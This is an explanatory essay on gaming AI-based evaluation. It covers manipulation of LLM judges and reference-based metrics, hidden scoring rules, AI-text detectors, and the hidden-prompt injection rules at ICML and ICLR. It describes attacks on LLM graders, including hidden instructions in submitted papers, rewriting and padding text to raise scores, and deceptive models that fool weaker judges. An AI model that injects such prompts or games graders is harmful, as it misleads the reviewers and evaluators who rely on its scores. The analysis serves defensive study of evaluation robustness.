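The judges agreed best with people, but most manipulations raised the scores they gave. The judges had references too, so a reference alone doesn't protect a judge from manipulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when it graded texts and none when it only decided which statements the texts supported.

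The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of resistance to manipulation on their own, because a metric that gave random scores would also pass nearly every manipulation test. The same-source question partly had this problem, since it missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. The statement-by-statement metric missed only three, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain its resistance.

All three misses involved texts that a model wrote from very little input, such as the question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini scored medical answers written this way more than a standard deviation above the original answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues count this as a failure, but a model with some medical knowledge can answer well from the question alone, so the judges may sometimes have been right to score these answers higher.

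The statement-by-statement metric agrees with human ratings considerably less than a judge does, so a judge is probably the better choice where nobody games the scores. But human ratings are an imperfect standard. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people, too, rated reviews more highly after someone added meaningless text.

### How much of the guarantee survives

The data-processing inequality applies to exact information, averaged over many texts, but an evaluator has only a language model's estimate. Xu, Lu and colleagues show that if the estimate stays within ε of the true value however a text is rewritten, then rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. In the example, an ε of 0.05 would allow a rise of 0.1, more than half of an honest text's score. Nobody knows ε for a real metric, and it may be large for texts unlike the model's usual inputs.

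Rephrasing reviews of ICLR 2026 papers raised their GEM scores by 0.07 standard deviations, although it added no facts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the rise was 0.25. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the rephrased reviews were better organised and so easier to match with the reference. If so, the rephrasing partly made the reviews clearer, which an evaluator needn't mind.

Single scores are also noisy. In the example, an honest text loses a point 16% of the time. An applicant who writes "good" regardless of the truth outscores an honest one in about 25% of comparisons, loses in 38%, and ties in the rest. Longer texts and additional references would reduce this noise.

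Both studies used a fixed list of manipulations, and neither tested a writer who keeps revising until the score goes up. That approach raised scores the most with AI reviewers of papers. Robertson and Koyejo describe one attack such a writer might find, packing the text with details about the source whether or not they are useful. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because the writer is adding information rather than only rewriting. For example, a bookkeeper could name every client and software package that the former manager might mention.

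### What could serve as the reference

The applicant mustn't see the reference or influence it. Anyone who can see it can copy it.

This method suits exam answers best, because a teacher can compare them with an unpublished model answer, and an answer that covers more of its points is usually better. The teacher could also compare them with other students' answers, but if most of the class makes the same mistake, answers that repeat it will score well.

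A submitted paper is harder to score this way. Referees' reports aren't independent of it, because the author wrote what the referees read. If the author plays up a strength and the referee repeats it, the paper and the report will match. A replication by another team would be independent, as would the results of running the author's code, but few papers have either by the time of review. An editor could more easily score the referees, by comparing each report with others on the same paper. This would reward referees for reading the paper, which many in Hakobyan's model don't do.

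For a résumé, the reference could be a letter the employer gets directly from a former manager, though this fails if the manager asks the bookkeeper to draft it. A truthful résumé from a bad bookkeeper matches the letter as well as a truthful one from a good bookkeeper, so the score can't distinguish them. The employer could instead use the score to decide how far to trust the résumé, and then judge what the résumé says. But this gives applicants a reason to exaggerate again. If writing "good" instead of "bad" adds w to the value an applicant expects from applying, and each point of score is worth s, the applicant gains by exaggerating whenever w is greater than 0.36s.

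Even an employer with a letter for every applicant can benefit from honest résumés when places are scarce. In the example, 80% of applicants with a "good" letter are good, compared with 94% of those who also have an honest "good" text. This second group is about a third of all applicants. But an employer with hundreds of applicants will probably collect letters only for finalists, so this method can't help with the first cut. None of these experiments scored a résumé or a submitted paper.

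### When the referees use the same model

Two texts can match because the same model wrote them. Suppose an AI-written report gets a paper's quality right 60% of the time, but two such reports on the same paper agree 95% of the time. Each scores 0.45 with the other as the reference. A careful human who is right 80% of the time agrees with the AI report in 56% of cases and scores 0.06 against it.

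Scored against a careful human's report, the human report gets 0.18 and the AI report gets 0.06. Submitting the AI report becomes the better strategy once about 24% of the references come from the model, even without counting the time it saves.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that their metric might unfairly rank GPT-4o highest if every referee submitted reviews by GPT-4o. Robertson and Koyejo's results may already show a similar effect. They compared each review with other texts, most of which came from GPT-4o-mini. Reviews in which GPT-4o-mini had misreported a paper's results scored 0.89, almost as high as its faithful reviews (0.90) and higher than those by ICLR's actual reviewers (0.82).

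The theory mostly assumes that people don't coordinate. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models' answers. They found that a predicting model could help to identify deceptive answers from models more than 100 times its size, whereas judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They also state a theorem that, if everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. But the theorem covers only people who report or distort their own opinions. People who use the same chatbot can also agree on what it says, and the paper leaves collusion largely to future research.

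Giving no credit for what a chatbot would find anyway may help. In tests on reviews for ICLR 2023, several large models outscored the average human reviewer on GEM, even when Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues gave no credit for information in the abstract. When they also gave no credit for strengths and weaknesses that the authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. An editor could also take reference reviews only from referees who have agreed not to use a language model, but ICML found hundreds of referees breaking such an agreement.

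## Secrecy and AI-text detectors

Collecting independent references takes time, so most evaluators will try something quicker first. They can keep the scoring rule secret, so that applicants don't know what to aim for, or use a detector, which is a program that flags text a language model seems to have written.

### When hiding the rule backfires

Applicants can't tailor their writing to a rule they don't know, and in the Kenyan phone experiment the standard rule became less accurate once participants could see it. But Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

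A secret detection method can still catch careless people after it leaks. To catch reviewers who broke their promise not to use language models, ICML put hidden instructions in the papers it sent them, which subtly changed any review a model wrote. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, but it still caught hundreds of reviewers.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that a partial leak can be worse for the evaluator than publishing the rule, because after a leak applicants respond to a slightly wrong version of it. They define the "price of opacity" as the evaluator's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when it publishes the same rule.

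In the worked example with k = 5, suppose all applicants make the same wrong guess about the cut-off. The employer's error rates are then:

| Cut-off in use | Published | Hidden, guess 0.05 too low | Hidden, guess 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 15% |

If the cut-off is 0.7 but applicants guess that it is 0.65, qualified applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.65 raise their scores to 0.65 and stop, while those who start between 0.65 and 0.7 think they have already passed. The employer rejects both groups. If applicants guess 0.75 instead, only qualified applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.55 give up, but some who start above 0.7 do unnecessary work.

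Secrecy therefore helps an employer who made no allowance for gaming and hurts one who did.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the evaluator's errors whenever it changes the verdict on more than twice as many applicants as the evaluator would misjudge under the published rule. Some of the changed verdicts may correct those mistakes, but the corrections can't outnumber the mistakes, so more than half of the changes must be new errors. Each change is a rejection of someone who would have been accepted under the published rule.

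They also simulated borrowers using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. Each borrower guessed the lender's rule from a sample of earlier decisions. With small samples, the lender's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than when the rule was published, and with 4,096 decisions each it was still about 4 points lower. In a version that used the site's real social network, one borrower would have got a loan without changing her application. She saw mostly refusals among her contacts, so she changed it, and the lender refused it.

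The simulated borrowers in the main experiments trusted their guesses and stopped exactly at the line they had guessed. A real applicant who was unsure would go further to be safe, which takes no effort when a chatbot does the rewriting. The result therefore matters more for choices such as which course to take than for the wording of a cover letter.

### Applicants who respond to last year's rule

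*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time and know only the rules the evaluator used earlier, much as students know previous years' admission cut-offs. The applicants respond to an average of those rules that gives less weight to older ones.

Suppose a firm has long favoured bookkeepers who put software skills at the top of their résumés, then realises it should favour those who put experience with clients there. A good bookkeeper has both but can put only one at the top. If the firm announces the change, good applicants switch at once. If it doesn't, they go by past rounds of hiring, and the firm keeps rejecting them until the new rule outweighs the old one. That takes seven rounds if applicants give each round 0.9 times the weight of the next, and 69 rounds if they give it 0.99 times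 the weight.

Shao and colleagues prove that, in some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of 0.9 or 0.99. In others, it multiplies them by the largest number of different honest applications that people could turn into the same one. This second increase happens because applicants who don't know the rule may rewrite their applications even when no version would pass, and the evaluator can't tell what they started with. When the rule is published, applicants with no chance of passing have no reason to change anything, so the applications the evaluator rejects are honest and it can learn more from them.

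These are worst cases, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it. An employer that seldom changes its rule faces less risk. One of the algorithms in the paper changes the rule only after several mistakes, which gives applicants time to adjust.

### Publishing part of the rule

An evaluator can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and applicants at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 1 point. The best published cut-off is 2, the highest possible score, but everyone above 1 can reach it, so the evaluator wrongly accepts the applicants between 1 and 1.9, who make up 45% of the total.

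Suppose instead that applicants think there is a 90% chance the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10% chance it is 2, and the evaluator confirms only that it is one of the two. An applicant who goes from 1.8 to 2 loses 0.2 and adds only 0.1 to their estimated chance of acceptance. Unqualified applicants therefore never go beyond 1.9, and the evaluator rejects them. Qualified applicants lose at most 0.1 by going to 2, so they do, and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

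The example works because applicants are badly wrong about the odds. They would probably learn better once they saw who got in.

Hikri and Rosenfeld instead assume that applicants are cautious and make changes only if they will then pass under every rule the evaluator might use. In one of their examples, a firm says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for the other, and some will find that too much work. In simulations, accuracy was usually highest with moderate ambiguity. In one simulation, the burden on qualified applicants fell and then rose slightly as the list of possible rules grew.

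Keeping only the cut-off vague achieves less. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this has the same effect as changing how hard it is for applicants to raise their scores, so it can't make the evaluator more accurate than it could be with honest applicants.

Applicants who can rewrite without effort have no reason to be this cautious, since even a small chance of success justifies the change. Partial disclosure therefore works better for interviews that require preparation than for written applications.

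### A secret prompt for a public model

An employer that screens with a language model can keep secret which model it uses and how it prompts that model. The bookkeeper gets only one verdict from a real application, perhaps weeks later, but can get as many scores as they want by testing drafts on a public model, for cents each. If the employer uses one of the few leading models, the bookkeeper can try them all.

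The prompt affects how closely AI reviewers' scores match human reviewers' scores. Hatzel and colleagues compared AI reviewers' scores for accepted papers with the human reviewers' average, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from that average by 0.58 points with its best prompt and by 0.88 on average over all five prompts. No prompt was best for every model.

But an applicant choosing between drafts needs to know only which one scores higher. In the earlier peer-review experiments, a stricter prompt barely changed how much rewriting could raise scores, and an abstract tuned to one model often scored better with another too. Hatzel and colleagues found smaller gains when simulated authors used the reviewer's own model and prompt, but didn't test whether those gains carry over to a different model or prompt.

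A secret prompt therefore probably hides the standard applicants must meet and the facts the employer cares about, but little about which writing styles the model favors. The employer needs applicants to know the criteria but not the favored styles. A bookkeeper who knows that the firm wants somebody to chase unpaid invoices can describe having done that, which gives the firm useful information. Employers would do better to publish the criteria and keep the exact prompt private, without relying on it staying secret.

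### How a detector can increase the use of AI

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) show in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* that AI-text detectors can encourage people to use AI and to submit bad AI writing, even though detectors are meant to discourage AI use, or at least bad AI writing.

In their model, a writer first decides what share of the work, α, to give to a language model. The draft, m(α), is a weighted average of what the model would write alone and what the writer would. The writer then edits the draft into a final text, z. The detector measures one attribute of that text, such as how often it uses words like "delve", and flags the text if the attribute is above a threshold. The writer maximises

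U = Q(z) − βF(z) − γ(1 − α) − C(m(α), z).

Q is the quality of the text, F is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, and β is the penalty for getting flagged. γ now stands for the extra effort of writing everything oneself, and C is the effort of editing. The model's own text always has more of the flagged attribute than the writer's.

A detector can backfire. Suppose an author can write a paper's introduction or have a chatbot write it, with equal effort. The chatbot's version would have better arguments but more stock phrases, and each stock phrase lowers an introduction's quality by one point. The detector flags any text that contains stock phrases, even if the author wrote it.

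| | Author's draft | Chatbot's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 10 | 13.5 |
| Loss from stock phrases | 2 | 6 |
| Payoff without a detector | 8 | 7.5 |
| Effort of editing the phrases out | 4 | 7 |
| Payoff with a detector, after editing | 6 | 6.5 |

Without a detector, the author writes the introduction and doesn't edit it. With a detector, either draft needs editing, which removes the chatbot's main disadvantage, so the author has the chatbot write the whole draft. The author switches because the chatbot's draft takes only 3 points more effort to edit, while its extra stock phrases would have lowered the quality by 4 points if left in. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is enough for some writers to use AI more. A harsher penalty doesn't prevent this, since any penalty above 1.5 has the same effect in the example.

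The detector can't increase AI use if editing is impossible, or if the attribute it flags doesn't make the text worse, but it can still lower the text's quality. Suppose the chatbot's arguments are worth 16, editing is too much work, and the detector flags any text with more than three stock phrases. Without the detector, the author leaves everything to the chatbot and the quality is 10. With it, the author can give the chatbot only a quarter of the work, and the quality falls to 8.5 because losing most of the better arguments outweighs having fewer stock phrases.

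If good and bad bookkeepers are equally likely to use chatbots, an employer who rejects everyone a detector flags is in effect rejecting people at random. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors misclassify text by non-native English writers. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the writers whose expertise became easier to judge with ChatGPT's help were those from countries where English isn't the main language.

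### Why the flagged words rise and then fall

In the model, the flagged attribute rises or stays the same when people get access to a language model, because the language model's text contains more of it. It then falls or stays the same when the detector is introduced. In the second example, the number of stock phrases rises from 2 to 6 with the language model, then falls to 3 with the detector.

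In the first example, it falls from 2 to 0 when the detector is introduced, while the chatbot's share of the work rises from none to all. A drop in words people associate with AI is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped using AI.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for the pattern in abstracts of computer-science papers on the preprint site arXiv, sampling 3,000 a month from 2013 to 2025. They divided the data into nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window, they took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most between the first and second years and had a language model sort them into style words and topic words. They then counted the words of each type that rose and then fell in frequency. Far more style words rose and fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier window. The number of topic words that did so changed much less.

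This may be because authors began to avoid words that readers had learned to associate with chatbots, or because newer models use those words less. Jagadeesan and colleagues make no causal claim.

In the model, writers know exactly what the detector will flag. In practice, someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's usually doesn't know this, and may change good sentences in case they are flagged.

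### Removing text that readers can't see

To deal with hidden text without judging anyone's style, an evaluator can give the language model only what a person would see on the page. Removing hidden text shrinks M(a), the set of texts an applicant can submit, without changing the score of any visible text, whereas penalising AI-sounding prose changes the scoring rule, f.

Deleting hidden text also doesn't require the employer to work out what the applicant intended. Someone who unknowingly used a template with hidden words in it isn't harmed when software deletes them, but would be turned down by an employer that rejects every file containing them. If applicants move the hidden keywords or claims into the visible text, a recruiter can at least read and question them.

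Some conferences look for hidden instructions in submissions and punish the authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that had three language models score every paper and scanned the submissions for attempts to manipulate the models. The Blog of the APA's *llm usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected without review because of a hidden prompt.

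### The rules at two conferences

Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can reject all of an author's submissions for one attempt at prompt injection, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

Rejecting all of an author's papers because one contains a hidden prompt is a strong deterrent. Suppose an author has four papers under review, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, and a hidden prompt would make one of them certain to get in. If getting caught means losing all four, the prompt is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 43%. If the author would lose only the paper with the prompt, that threshold rises to 75%.

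Under its 2026 rules, ICLR treats a hidden prompt as collusion if it leads to a favourable AI-written review, and holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. ICML's rule is easier to enforce because the organisers only have to find the prompt and don't have to show how it affected a review.

Neither conference forbids AI-written style. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with tasks such as writing proofs, designing experiments and interpreting results. It recommends, but does not require, disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper or making it more readable. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, and a substantial falsehood may lead to rejection even if a language model produced it.

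In its response to AI-written papers and reviews in 2026, ICLR said it would use detectors to pick out suspect reviews and then rely on area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewers. It listed false claims, misrepresentations and invented references as offences, which an area chair can check for by comparing the review with the paper.
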